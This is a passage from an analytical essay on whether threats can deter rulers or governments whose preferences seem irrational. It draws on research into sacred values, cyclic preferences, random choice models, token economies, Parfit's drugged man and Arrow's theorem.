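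Critics call this position the myth of the "martyr state". Andrew Grotto, a national security analyst, examined it in *Is Iran a Martyr State?* (2009). He wrote that because the claim was so new and its supporters so sure of it, one would expect an "avalanche of credible evidence". Grotto did not find it, according to Matt Duss, a writer quoted in The American Conservative's *Iran Still Isn't a Martyr-State*.

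Lewis's evidence looks thin for such a large conclusion. He cites speeches, articles and schoolbooks that tell young Iranians to prepare for martyrdom, but leaders who ask others to die may not want to die themselves. He also infers what a government would do from what terrorists do. And he relies heavily on Ahmadinejad, although Iran's constitution gives final authority over foreign policy to the supreme leader, then Ali Khamenei. The American Conservative's *Revisiting The Martyr-State Myth* describes the president as comparatively powerless and says that the apocalyptic reading of his words was also misleading.

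Lewis even mentioned a date, 22 August, by which Ahmadinejad had promised to answer the United States about the nuclear programme. That year it fell on the anniversary of Muhammad's night journey to heaven. Lewis thought it far from certain that Iran planned anything cataclysmic for that day, but wise to bear the possibility in mind. No attack came. That doesn't refute him, since he had made no firm prediction and Iran had no nuclear weapon to use, but it shows how little anyone could learn about policy from the religious calendar.

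Specialists who study how Iran makes decisions mostly side with Grotto. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *How Does Religion Really Influence Iranian Nuclear Policy?* rejects the idea that "martyrdom rules in Tehran". A Lawfare review of a book by Vali Nasr finds that Iran's leaders from the last shah to Khamenei put survival first. Neither can prove what a leader privately believes, and the Iranian government's actions under threat are better evidence than its schoolbooks. But giving up on deterrence would require positive evidence that Iran's leaders have apocalyptic motives, which Lewis did not supply.

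Grotto's article discusses a weaker claim that is easier to believe. Michael Oren, then Israel's ambassador in Washington, reported that some Israeli experts thought Iran's leaders might sacrifice half their people to eradicate Israel. A government that would accept such losses would be terrifying, but there would be a limit to what it would accept, and an enemy could deter it by threatening losses beyond that limit.

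### Experiments on sacred values

Psychologists have studied people who say they would not trade one of their values for anything. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) ran experiments inside surveys of settlers, refugees and students in the West Bank and Gaza. The researchers counted a value as sacred if the person refused to trade it for peace, however much their people would benefit. By this test, 46 per cent of the settlers held the Land of Israel sacred, over 80 per cent of the refugees held the right of return sacred, and 54 per cent of the students held both that right and Jerusalem sacred.

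The researchers then randomly divided each group into thirds. One third judged a hypothetical peace deal that required a painful concession. Another judged the same deal with a material benefit added, and the rest judged it with a symbolic concession by the other side. Each group considered two deals, and the table shows one of them.

| Group | The concession | Material addition | Symbolic addition |
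|---|---|---|---|
| 601 Jewish Israeli settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank | The United States gives Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| 719 Palestinian students, half of them supporters of Hamas or Islamic Jihad | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
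| 535 Palestinian refugees | Refugees give up the right to return to homes in Israel | The United States and the European Union give Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

People who disliked the concession but did not hold the issue sacred objected less when the deal included money, as a bargaining theorist would expect. Adding money made those who held it sacred angrier and more willing to support violence against the deal. Among them, symbolic concessions cut by about half the odds that a student would express intense anger and disgust and the odds that a refugee would feel joy at news of a suicide attack. The symbolic concessions did not seem to make anyone more confident that the deal would work.

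Lexical priority does not explain these reactions, because if land came first and money only broke ties, adding money could not make a deal worse. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod (2008) suggest that people take the offer of money as an insult. If so, selling Jerusalem is a different and worse outcome than conceding it. When they asked families and supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers how much compensation a bomber's family should receive, 10,000 dinars was more acceptable than 100,000, and a million was much less acceptable still. The families would take some help after losing a wage earner and perhaps a house, but a large sum would make it look as if the martyr had died for money.

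Preferences like these can be transitive. Atran (2025) goes further in *What Sustains Wars*, writing that "devoted actors", people bound to a group and its sacred values, can violate the transitivity of preferences. The peace-deal experiments cannot show this, because different people judged the different versions of each deal, and a cycle has to occur within one person's choices. Some of his other evidence suggests a firm ranking. When he and his colleagues asked fighters for and against Islamic State in Iraq to imagine that their group had abandoned its sacred value, the most devoted chose the value over the group.

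The experiments also do not show that sacred values outrank everything. Ginges and colleagues deny that such values are infinite, and the effect of the symbolic concessions supports their view. Atran reports similar reactions among leaders. Mousa Abu Marzouk, then deputy chairman of Hamas, grew angry when the researchers added American aid to a proposed deal, and said, "We do not sell ourselves for any amount." When they suggested an Israeli apology for 1948 instead, he called it important "as a beginning" but not enough. Atran concedes that such remarks may be posturing, and that his theory does not directly model how leaders decide.

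*Reframing Sacred Values* also addresses the objection that all these values are only "pseudo-sacred", since nobody can devote unlimited time and resources to any one of them. It replies that an observer who explains every refusal by some hidden, larger reward predicts nothing. This charge of circularity is fair, but a refusal to sell at the prices offered is not evidence that no price exists. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* found 55 of 256 possible peace deals that representative samples of both Israelis and Palestinians valued above the status quo. Popular elements included freedom of movement, open access to holy sites and recognition of Israel as a Jewish nation state. However, these results are for whole groups, and a minority who would accept none of the deals could still wreck an agreement.

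Most of this research tested offers, whereas deterrence uses threats. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran’s nuclear program*, tested both on 1,997 Iranians recruited online. Participants judged a deal in which Iran and Israel would each give up their nuclear programmes. Some read that Iran would also receive $40 billion, and others that it would face further United Nations sanctions if it refused. About 14 per cent of those who read about nuclear energy held the programme sacred. In this minority, the money and the threat lowered approval of the deal and raised the anger that participants expected it to cause.

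The result matters because a threat that hardens resistance is worse than one that merely fails, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers found no significant difference between the effects of the money and the threat and pooled the two, so they did not isolate the effect of the threat. The fall in approval was barely significant. They found no such backlash among people who read about nuclear weapons, but only 75 of those people held the programme sacred, too few to rule one out. A difference between energy and weapons would fit the government's rhetoric, since many Iranian religious leaders had declared the use of nuclear weapons forbidden.

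People in the experiment were also asked to accept losing something they thought was theirs by right. Deterrence usually requires only that the adversary leave things as they are, which may be less humiliating. But this difference is smaller if the adversary regards the attack as a sacred duty.

### Moral values that people trade off consistently

A later experiment found that people weighed grave moral values against each other very consistently. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) asked 1,745 American adults how a country should end a war it was certain to win. In one scenario, fighting on with conventional weapons would kill 6 million soldiers, and bombing 4 million civilians to death would save nearly all of those soldiers. Participants could also choose a mixture, in which every four civilians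 killed would save about six soldiers. The researchers varied these numbers across 21 scenarios and asked each time what felt morally right.

They tested the answers against the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Roughly, if someone's choices show, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that one outcome is at least as good as another, no other choice may show that the second is better. Random answers broke this rule a median of 61 times. Between 71 and 78 per cent of participants, depending on the version, never broke it.

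Most participants (71 per cent) chose a compromise at least once, accepting some civilian deaths to save more soldiers. They also sensibly adjusted how much weight they gave to each group's lives. When the soldiers were conscripts and the civilians had opposed the war, the average answers gave civilian lives a weight of 0.61 and soldiers' lives 0.39. The weight on civilians rose to 0.80 when the soldiers were volunteers, and fell to 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war.

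This counts against the idea that moral conviction in itself makes people unable to weigh costs. It is weaker evidence about sacred values in a real conflict. The participants each earned a dollar for judging a war between two imaginary countries, and were not asked to give up anything sacred to them, such as a holy city.

The two bodies of research conflict less than they appear to. In the American study, 367 people gave the same extreme answer every time, such as sparing every civilian however many soldiers would die. They never broke the axiom, since someone who always puts civilians first is as consistent as someone who strikes a balance. The study supports Beres's view that an unusual ranking can be orderly. It also shows that people with an orderly ranking may make the same choice however the trade-off changes, at least within the range the researchers tried.

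### Limits on what a government may threaten

The example of the ruler with three values represented the country and the movement as numbers. Most people in real countries and movements will have no say in whether their leaders attack. Guzmán and colleagues note that outrage at the bombing of civilians in the Second World War led to a revision of the Geneva rules, which now prohibit deliberate or indiscriminate attacks on civilians.

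The First Additional Protocol of 1977 also forbids threats of violence whose main purpose is to spread terror among civilians. It protects places of worship that form part of a people's cultural or spiritual heritage, even from reprisals. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the Protocol, and several nuclear powers hold that its new rules do not cover nuclear weapons. Even so, it forbids many of the threats that might seem most likely to influence an enemy who does not fear for his country.

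Beres and Chain recommend "unorthodox threats of reprisal or punishment" against such an enemy, and suspect that what he values most will be religious. Taken literally, this could mean threatening a shrine. The case for doing so is that a threat harms nobody if it works, and that destroying a shrine is far less bad than a nuclear war. But if the threat fails, a government that meant it is committed to a crime that can no longer prevent the attack. A government that is bluffing must hide the bluff from an enemy with every reason to look for it. The shrine also belongs to believers in other countries who have done nothing, and the experiments on sacred values suggest that threatening it might enrage many of them.

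Law and morality also affect whether a threat is believable. An enemy may reasonably doubt that a democracy would bomb a holy city or kill a leader's children.

Governments have more freedom to threaten an enemy's armed forces and weapons, and to freeze a movement's money. Denial raises fewer objections still, because defences that stop an attack need not harm bystanders. It is also one of the few methods that can work on a ruler who gives his cause lexical priority. Another is to convince him that attacking would damage the cause, which depends more on argument than on weapons. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* found that a message of this kind could shift the attitudes of non-religious Israelis, who read that continued conflict threatened their country's democracy. But changing an attitude in a survey is very different from deciding not to attack, and a ruler is unlikely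 to take advice about his cause from the government he wants to destroy, though he might take it from a cleric or an ally he trusts.

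## Whether threats can work without a consistent ordering

Beres would give up on threats against a mad adversary because he thinks that behaviour without a consistent ranking of outcomes is random. But a ruler can lack a dependable ranking in several ways, which affect threats differently. His preferences may form a cycle, they may be transitive but keep changing (which would also count as madness under some of Beres's looser descriptions), or he may disregard consequences when he acts. Threatening punishment is useless in principle only against a ruler who disregards consequences, and such a ruler's preferences may be consistent.

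### A ruler whose preferences form a cycle

Suppose a ruler can attack a neighbour, blockade its ports or do nothing. He prefers attacking to blockading because blockades are slow and bring little glory, and he prefers blockading to doing nothing because doing nothing looks weak. But he prefers doing nothing to attacking because he might lose his army in a war. We cannot use the condition for deterrence to predict what someone with such cyclic preferences will do.

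A threat can still deter an adversary who prefers attack to blockade, blockade to restraint, and restraint to attack. If his neighbour's ally threatens him with a humiliating defeat, he may come to prefer blockade to attack. His preferences among the three are then transitive, with blockade first, restraint second and attack last. He will therefore reject attack in whatever order he considers the options, although the threat has only made attack less appealing and has not made him more consistent in general.

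| Threat | Attack or blockade? | Blockade or restraint? | Restraint or attack? | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack | Blockade | Restraint | None |
| A penalty for attacking that he always takes into account | Blockade | Blockade | Restraint | Blockade |
| A penalty for attacking that he considers only when comparing war with peace | Attack | Blockade | Restraint | None |
| A penalty for blockading that he always takes into account | Attack | Restraint | Restraint | Restraint |

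For the threat to work, the ruler must weigh the penalty in every comparison where he would otherwise prefer attack. Suppose the ally threatens the ruler's army instead of his glory. The ruler considers his army when he compares attack with peace, but he already prefers peace. When he compares attack with a blockade, he considers only glory, so the threat to his army doesn't change his preference and the cycle remains.

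Oddly, the ally might do best to threaten to punish only the blockade. The ruler already prefers restraint to attack, so if a penalty makes him prefer restraint to the blockade too, restraint becomes his best option. This would be risky. If the ally was wrong about the cycle and the ruler really preferred attack to restraint, making only the blockade less attractive would push him towards war. Threatening to punish both would be safer.

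The psychologist Amos Tversky reported similar cycles from laboratory experiments in his 1969 paper "Intransitivity of Preferences". He offered people five gambles. The first gave a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5. Each of the others raised the chance by one twenty-fourth and cut the prize by 25 cents, so the last gave an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4. Participants saw each chance as a slice of a wheel, and the slices for neighbouring gambles were hard to tell apart. Some participants chose the larger prize whenever they compared neighbouring gambles, but the better chance when they compared the first with the last. Tversky had screened 18 students and kept the eight who seemed most inclined to choose this way, so his results can't be used to estimate how common such cycles are.

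A ruler with the same habit might escalate to war in small steps, each adding a risk too slight for him to notice, although he would have refused to take them all at once. A threat that grew gradually with each step could therefore fail to deter him. He would be more likely to notice a large penalty attached to one clearly marked step.

### A ruler who keeps changing his mind

Economists and psychologists often describe the choices of someone with unstable preferences by a logit rule, which gives the probability of an act instead of a definite prediction:

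P(attack) = 1 / (1 + e^(−V/s)).

Here V is how much better attacking is than refraining, on average, once the ruler has allowed for the threat. The noise term s measures how much his valuations vary around their averages. If s is very small, he nearly always chooses the option that is better on average. He is equally likely to attack or refrain if V is zero, and nearly so if s is very large.

Suppose a threat lowers V from +2 to −2. The table shows the effect on rulers who differ only in s.

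| Noise s | Chance of attack without the threat | Chance of attack with the threat | Chance of at least one attack in ten crises with the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 2% | 17% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% | 72% |
| 4 | 62% | 38% | 99% |
| 10 | 55% | 45% | More than 99% |

When s is 1, the threat succeeds by most standards because it makes a probable attack improbable, but when s is 10, the same threat hardly matters. A larger threat would still work on this noisier ruler. If the ally could lower V to −20, his chance of attacking would also fall to 12 per cent. Whether any threat could lower V that far depends on how much he has to lose.

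The last column shows that a 12 per cent chance of attack in each crisis gives about a 72 per cent chance of at least one attack in ten crises. This might be an excellent result if the attacks are border raids, because the expected number falls from nearly nine to just over one, but it would be a catastrophe if they are nuclear. To keep the risk over ten crises below 10 per cent, the ally would have to reduce the chance in each to about 1 per cent, which requires a V of about −4.5 when s is 1. Avoiding crises would also help, since even at 12 per cent per crisis the risk over three is 32 per cent.

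These sums treat the crises as independent. In practice, a ruler may stay angry through several crises in a row and calm through the next few. The chance of at least one attack would then be lower than 72 per cent, but attacks would tend to cluster.

Some evidence suggests that the strain of a crisis could raise s. In *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies* (Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih, 2015), students chose between sure amounts of money and gambles. Some then did a demanding memory task for 60 to 90 minutes to tire them, while the rest watched nature films and cartoons. When the students chose again, the tired group had not become reliably bolder or more cautious on average. But their attitudes to risk had shifted more between sessions than the other group's, with some students becoming bolder and others more cautious. The researchers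 had also expected tired students to fall back on simpler strategies, but found no evidence of this.

The experiment involved 72 students and small sums, and an hour of memory tests is a poor substitute for a week without sleep. But if exhausted leaders react the same way, an ultimatum with a short deadline could partly defeat itself. It would lower V by making attack look worse, but raise s by giving the leader no time to rest or reconsider.

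### A man who ignores the consequences

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit described a man whom no threat could move. A robber breaks into the man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens his safe. The police are fifteen minutes away. The man fears that the robber will kill the whole family even if he gets the gold in the safe, because they could help the police find him. So the man swallows a drug that briefly makes him extremely irrational. He tells the robber that he loves his children and therefore invites him to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says that the pain is agony and asks for more. The robber can no longer make him open the safe, so he might as well run.

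The drugged man in Parfit's example still loves his children and hates pain. His ranking of outcomes could be complete and transitive, with the death of his children at the bottom. But because of the drug, his actions no longer follow from his preferences, so in Zagare's terms he has lost his instrumental rationality. The example is therefore good evidence that some conceivable people are immune to threats, but not that inconsistent preferences make them immune. The ruler with the cycle, by contrast, has inconsistent preferences but acts on each of them.

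The robber also has a harder task than a government that wants to deter an attack. He needs the owner to do one particular thing, and a man who acts at random is unlikely to dial the right combination. The government needs its adversary not to attack. A drugged ruler would ignore its threats, but he would probably be bad at planning an invasion too. He would be most dangerous where an attack needs only a single order, as it might if missiles were ready to launch. Parfit allows that the owner might harm himself or his children before the police come, but thinks the risk is small because the owner has no gun.

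### Becker's random shoppers

Changing people's circumstances can influence them without a threat, and in 1962 the economist Gary Becker worked out how even people who choose at random respond to such a change. Critics had complained that real households neither maximise anything nor have transitive preferences. Becker replied in *Conducta irracional y teoría económica*, the Spanish version of his article, that one of the main predictions of economics depends on neither assumption. When the price of a good rises, people buy less of it, even if they receive enough extra income to afford what they bought before.

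He imagined "impulsive" households that are equally likely to pick any combination of goods that uses up their budget. Suppose such a household has $100 to spend on meat and bread, which both cost $1 a pound. Some weeks it buys nearly all meat and some weeks nearly all bread, but on average it buys 50 pounds of each. The price of meat then doubles, and the household's income rises to $150 so that it can still buy 50 pounds of each. The most meat it can now afford is 75 pounds, so its average purchase of meat falls to 37.5 pounds, while its average purchase of bread rises to 75. The household still chooses at random, but it buys less meat on average because fewer of the combinations it can afford contain a lot of meat.

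Becker also considered "inert" households that go on buying whatever they bought before, for as long as they can. At the new price, those that used to buy more than 50 pounds of meat can no longer afford their old combination. They will probably buy less meat on average, whatever rule they use to choose again. Cosma Shalizi's *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) concludes that Becker's argument makes assumptions about how people decide unnecessary, since the limits on their spending are enough to produce the result, though Becker himself thought he was defending ordinary economics.

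Punishment does not limit anyone's options in this way. Econlib, an economics website, points out that Becker's argument works only for constraints that directly affect the set of choices. A ruler whose enemy has threatened to bomb him can still order an attack. Suppose he chooses with equal probability among a missile strike, an invasion, a blockade, talks and doing nothing. The chance that he launches a strike or an invasion is 40 per cent, whether or not the enemy threatens retaliation. If the enemy destroys his missiles, four options remain and the chance falls to 25 per cent. If he has no army either, it falls to zero.

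Even denial does not persuade this ruler, because he does not care whether an attack is likely to succeed. Missile defences would stop his missiles but would not discourage him from firing them. Beres's third track, pre-emption and missile defence, is therefore well suited to dealing with him. It is less suited to the other two rulers, since a threat might stop them at much lower cost and with less risk of starting a war.

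Becker's reasoning is less exact when applied to war than to shopping. A budget gives a natural measure of how many combinations of goods contain a lot of meat, but nothing similar determines how many options a ruler has. If an analyst counts talks in Geneva and talks in Vienna as separate options, the calculated chance of an attack falls from 40 to 33 per cent, although the situation is the same. Becker was also explaining markets, in which the random variations of many households cancel out. He acknowledged that a single impulsive household would provide many exceptions to the rule. A state facing one erratic ruler in one crisis cannot rely on such variations cancelling out.

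According to Econlib, the economist Israel Kirzner also objected in the same year, replying that a market could not reach equilibrium unless some of the people in it acted purposefully. This objection is weaker here, because the state that destroys the missiles is acting purposefully.

### How to tell a cycle from a change of mind

An apparent cycle may only mean that someone changed his mind between choices. To allow for this, Tversky had his gamblers choose between each pair many times and looked at which gamble they chose more often. But a cycle in someone's majority choices does not prove a cycle in his preferences.

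To see why, suppose the ruler has three moods, each as common as the others and each with a transitive ordering:

- In an aggressive mood, he prefers attack to blockade and blockade to restraint.
- In a cautious mood, he prefers blockade to restraint and restraint to attack.
- In a proud mood, he prefers restraint to attack and attack to blockade, because he thinks half-measures are beneath him.

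The adversary prefers attack to blockade in two of his three moods, blockade to restraint in two, and restraint to attack in two. Someone who recorded his choices for a year would see a cycle, although his preferences were not cyclic on any single day.

The psychologist Michel Regenwetter and two colleagues, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober, took up this problem in a 2011 paper, "Transitivity of Preferences". They used a mixture model, which assumes that a person draws one transitive ordering at random from all the possible ones each time he chooses, and then follows it. Some orderings may come up much more often than others. The model limits how often a person can make each choice. For any three options X, Y and Z,

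P(X over Y) + P(Y over Z) − P(X over Z) ≤ 1.

This is called a triangle inequality. It holds for any mixture of transitive moods, because a ruler in such a mood who prefers X to Y and Y to Z must also prefer X to Z. The ruler with three moods just satisfies it, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1. If a ruler chose attack over blockade 90 per cent of the time, blockade over restraint 90 per cent of the time, and attack over restraint only 10 per cent of the time, the sum would be 1.7. No mixture of transitive moods could produce those choices, so his preferences would have to be cyclic at least some of the time.

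Regenwetter and his colleagues reconsidered Tversky's results and those of more than twenty other studies of people and animals. They concluded that many of the data sets offered as evidence of intransitive choice were consistent with transitive preferences that varied. This removed much of the reason to think cyclic preferences are common, though it did not prove that nobody has them.

### People with damage to the frontal lobe

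The same test has since helped settle what goes wrong in some people with brain injuries. The ventromedial frontal lobe, low in the middle of the front of the brain, becomes more active when people consider things they value more. Several earlier studies had found that people with damage there made more cyclical choices than others, and neurologists wondered whether they had lost the ability to choose rationally.

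*Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences during decision making* (Yu, Dana and Kable, 2022) compared 13 people with ventromedial frontal damage to 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe and 20 healthy people of similar age and education. Everyone chose between artworks, brands of chocolate bar and monetary gambles. In each category, they made some choices only once, among ten or eleven items. They also chose between every pair in a separate set of five items fifteen times, with the repetitions spread out to make them less likely to remember their earlier answers.

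The one-off choices confirmed the earlier findings. People with ventromedial damage made cyclical choices 9.9 per cent of the time, against 5.7 per cent for the healthy group. But the repeated choices gave a different result when the researchers applied the triangle inequalities.

| Group | People | Cyclical one-off choices | Tests of the mixture model | Tests that rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
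| Ventromedial frontal damage | 13 | 9.9% | 39 | 0 |
| Other frontal damage | 10 | 9.1% | 30 | 1 |
| Healthy | 20 | 5.7% | 60 | 5 |

None of the 39 tests on people with ventromedial damage rejected the mixture model, although one came very close. Yu and colleagues concluded that these people changed their minds more often but still had transitive preferences at each moment. They supported this with a model of how long each decision took, in which evidence builds up with random jitter until the person decides. Jitter was the only part of the model that differed significantly among the groups, and it was highest in the people with ventromedial damage. It plays much the same role as s in the logit rule.

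Four of the five rejections of transitivity in the healthy group involved gambles, which Tversky had also used. If all 20 healthy people had had transitive preferences, chance should have produced at most about one rejection among their gambles, so a few of them may have had truly cyclic preferences. If so, cyclic preferences are not a sign of madness or even of brain damage.

The study has limits as evidence about erratic rulers. The clinical groups were small, and the difference in cyclical choices between the ventromedial and healthy groups was barely significant. In a later review, *Economic and social values in the brain*, Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023) note that such effects are small where they appear and that some studies have not found them. They also describe a famous patient who could spend hours choosing a restaurant and still not decide. The experiment could not detect such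 indecision because everyone had to pick one item or the other.

Someone who pays no attention to the options can also easily satisfy the mixture model. A person who tossed a coin every time would choose each item half the time, and 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is well below 1. A person who had a cycle on half his days and the reverse cycle on the others would also pass. Passing the test therefore does not prove that someone has preferences a threat could work on. The patients were clearly not tossing coins, though. Even among the four who made significantly more cyclical choices than the healthy group, three chose the same item in all fifteen repetitions of at least one pair.

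*The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* (Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues, 2019) also compared people with simulated participants who chose at random. In each of 108 rounds, 33 healthy people divided tokens between two accounts that had different prices and an equal chance of being the one that paid out. The researchers counted violations of the same consistency axiom that Guzmán and colleagues used in their study of moral choices. Nobody was fully consistent, but the median participant broke the axiom 59 times, while a typical random chooser broke it about 4,570 times. The least consistent person broke it 2,873 times.

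All 33 of these people fall into the gap in Beres's scheme between a fully consistent ordering and none. Most were close enough to consistent that treating them as such would seldom have been a mistake. Kurtz-David and colleagues add that even a highly inconsistent participant put fewer tokens in an account when its price rose. This is weak evidence that inconsistent people respond to prices, because Becker's random shoppers would do the same on average. A higher price leaves fewer affordable combinations with many tokens in that account. The count of violations is better evidence, since a random chooser could not match it.

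### Prices and rewards on a psychiatric ward

In the early 1970s, economists studied people much closer to the popular idea of a madman than those who make a few inconsistent choices between lotteries. The subjects were patients in a "token economy" at Central Islip, a state psychiatric hospital in New York.

Psychologists had designed token economies as a treatment. As Liberman explains in *The Token Economy*, staff gave patients tokens for looking after themselves, working or behaving sociably, and patients exchanged them for things they valued, such as cigarettes, sweets, a single room or a visit home. Many of the patients had schizophrenia that had not responded well to drugs. At the peak, 110 of these programmes were running in the United States and Western Europe.

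Raymond Battalio, John Kagel and their colleagues realised that such a ward was a small economy in which they could record every purchase and change the prices. They published their first test of consumer theory on its long-term patients in 1973. *Token Economy and Animal Models for the Experimental Analysis of Economic Behavior* (Kagel and Battalio, 1980) describes the usual design. The researchers observed what each person bought at one set of prices, changed the prices for a time, and then restored them. In the ward study, and in a later one of rats working for drinks, purchases changed with the prices and mostly changed back when the old prices returned, though often not completely. The researchers suspected that their subjects had formed new habits in the meantime.

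Buying less of whatever became more expensive is what one would expect of people who notice prices and care about what they buy, but it is not proof, because random shoppers would also have done so. *Tests of Competing Theories of Consumer Choice and the Representative Consumer Hypothesis* (1987) treats Becker's model as the leading example of a process that produces the usual response to prices without any maximising. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, a history and critique of the model, reports that researchers have used it as the rival hypothesis in six experiments on demand. The lingering habits count slightly against purely random shopping, which would produce none, but Becker's inert households would also have such habits.

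Later work also made the test of consistency stricter. A patient who buys fewer cigarettes may have stopped wanting them, but he may also be saving his tokens or working less. A test based only on purchases can therefore show an inconsistency where the patient has sensibly changed how much he works or saves, or fail to detect a real one. In *On Testing the Utility Hypothesis*, Cox (1997) returned to token-economy data and extended the axiom of consistency to cover labour and asset holdings as well as spending.

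The token payments resemble deterrence more closely than the prices do. When staff pay a patient for washing, they change the consequences of his options but not the options themselves, as a threat does. Patients who acted at random or not at all would not respond to such payments. *A Review of Token Economy Treatment Programs for Psychiatric Inpatients*, which included only studies with some form of control, found that the programmes most improved work in the hospital, personal care and some psychotic behaviour. If the payments caused the improvement, many people with severe mental illness were weighing consequences.

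*A token economy project with chronic schizophrenic patients* describes a trial that weakens any simple inference from recovery on a ward to sensitivity to incentives. The trial introduced the parts of the treatment one at a time. Patients first got a stimulating programme of daily events, then free tokens, and only at the end had to earn their tokens by behaving appropriately. They improved in several respects, including dressing and initiative, but mostly before the last stage, which was accompanied by some psychiatric deterioration. Their improvement may have owed more to attention and activity than to earning tokens, though this does not mean that they ignored the incentive.

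### From the ward to a war

Kagel and Battalio chose long-term patients largely because an economy of ordinary volunteers would have cost too much. They answered doubts about such an unusual group by saying that only studies of other people in other conditions could establish how far the results extended. That advice is reasonable in consumer economics, where researchers can repeat an experiment with stutterers, students or rats, but deterrence researchers cannot repeat it with nuclear-armed rulers.

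Rewarding hospital patients with tokens differs greatly from deterring an enemy. Patients could learn what a token would buy by spending one, which gave them the kind of practice that Jervis thought statesmen lack. The hospital staff rewarded patients reliably, while it is uncertain whether an enemy will carry out a threat. Most importantly, a mild tendency was enough to change a ward's average cigarette consumption, but a tendency to hold back from nuclear war does little good if the ruler gives way to a contrary impulse once.

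None of these experiments tested threats of serious harm, and results from mild incentives may not extend to severe ones. When Kagel and Battalio sharply changed the relative prices of food and water for their rats, some hungry and thirsty animals left part of their income unspent instead of switching to the cheaper good, and they lost a dangerous amount of weight. Economic theory had not led the researchers to expect this. Rats are weak evidence about rulers, but a threat severe enough to outweigh the randomness in a ruler's choices might also disrupt those choices in ways that the logit rule leaves out.

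The experiments also provide little evidence about delusions, because the people with frontal damage had no reason to doubt that the chocolate bars were real. A ruler who believes that God has made his cities invulnerable may have transitive preferences and still ignore a threat to bomb them.

The patients on the ward could respond to the prices but had little power over the people who set them. Subjects with more freedom may try to change the terms instead. In a pilot for a Canadian study of cannabis, volunteers living in an experimental economy went on strike halfway through and won higher wages. In war, a ruler who faces a threat of retaliation can also try to weaken it by building shelters, finding allies or destroying the enemy's weapons.

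## Whether a government can have one ordering at all

A government's choices, unlike a patient's or a shopper's, usually come from several people who disagree. Even if each of them has a complete and transitive ordering, the government may not have one. Foreign observers may then see its choices contradict one another and wrongly conclude that its leaders are mad.

### A majority that goes round in circles

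Suppose three equally strong factions govern a country with a territorial claim and settle every question by majority vote. The country can attack, stall or concede.

- The hawks prefer attacking to stalling, and stalling to conceding.
- The cautious faction prefers stalling to conceding, and conceding to attacking.
- The impatient faction wants the dispute over. It prefers conceding to attacking, but attacking to stalling.

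The hawks and the impatient faction form a majority that prefers attacking to stalling. The hawks and the cautious faction form a majority that prefers stalling to conceding, and the cautious and impatient factions form one that prefers conceding to attacking. The government therefore has cyclic preferences, although none of its members do. The Strategy Bridge's *Social Choice* finds the same pattern among three people ranking baseball, basketball and soccer, and warns that the problem gets worse with more people and options.

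This government would be mad in Beres's sense, but its behaviour need not be random. As with a single ruler whose preferences form a cycle, whoever controls the agenda can get any option chosen by introducing it last. For example, if the factions first vote between attacking and stalling, and then between the winner and conceding, they concede. Factions that vote tactically would stall instead, but the order of the votes would still decide the outcome.

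Now suppose the country's neighbour threatens to retaliate, and the impatient faction comes to fear war more than delay. It still puts conceding first but prefers stalling to attacking. A majority then prefers stalling to each of the other options, so stalling wins whatever the agenda. The threat has deterred an attack even though the hawks' preferences haven't changed.

| Effect of the threat | Attack or stall? | Stall or concede? | Concede or attack? | Outcome |
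|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack | Stall | Concede | Depends on the agenda |
| The impatient faction now prefers stalling to attacking | Stall | Stall | Concede | Stall |
| The cautious faction now prefers conceding to stalling | Attack | Concede | Concede | Concede |
| The impatient faction grows angry and prefers attacking to conceding | Attack | Stall | Attack | Attack |

A planner who knew only that the government was inconsistent could not tell which of these results to expect. Knowing which faction a threat would move, and in which direction, would be more useful.

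The cycle depends on the impatient faction's unusual ranking. The options lie on a scale from soft to hard, with stalling in the middle, and only this faction likes stalling least. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that an odd number of voters cannot produce a majority cycle if each has a favourite point on such a scale and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. The threat in the second row breaks the cycle by giving the impatient faction a ranking that meets this condition. Cycles among three factions may also be uncommon. If each faction were equally likely to hold any of the six strict rankings, 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6 per cent, would produce a cycle. Real factions do not form their rankings at random, so this figure is only a rough guide.

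### Arrow's theorem

A different voting rule might seem to solve the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule can solve it completely. He considered rules that turn the rankings of two or more people into one complete and transitive ranking for the group. If there are at least three options, no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual orderings.
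- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how its members rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.
- No member is a dictator, whose preference between any two options becomes the group's whatever the others want.

Majority voting meets these conditions but sometimes fails to produce a transitive ranking. Awarding points for first, second and third place always produces one, but it breaks the third condition. If people change where they rank stalling, the group's ranking of attacking and conceding can reverse.

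A government may still have a consistent ordering under the theorem if its members broadly agree, or if they disagree along a single scale. The theorem rules out only a guarantee that covers every possible disagreement. It also assumes that each member's preferences are consistent, so it gives no reason to expect consistency from a government whose members are themselves confused.

A government can escape the theorem by letting one person decide. It can also require unanimity, so that it prefers one option to another only if every faction does. These preferences never form a cycle, but they are incomplete because they leave many pairs unranked. The hawks, the cautious and the impatient do not agree on any pair, so under this rule their government would continue its existing policy.

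If any faction in a government can veto a change of policy, a threat can prevent an attack if it convinces just one faction, but it can stop an attack already under way only if it convinces all of them.

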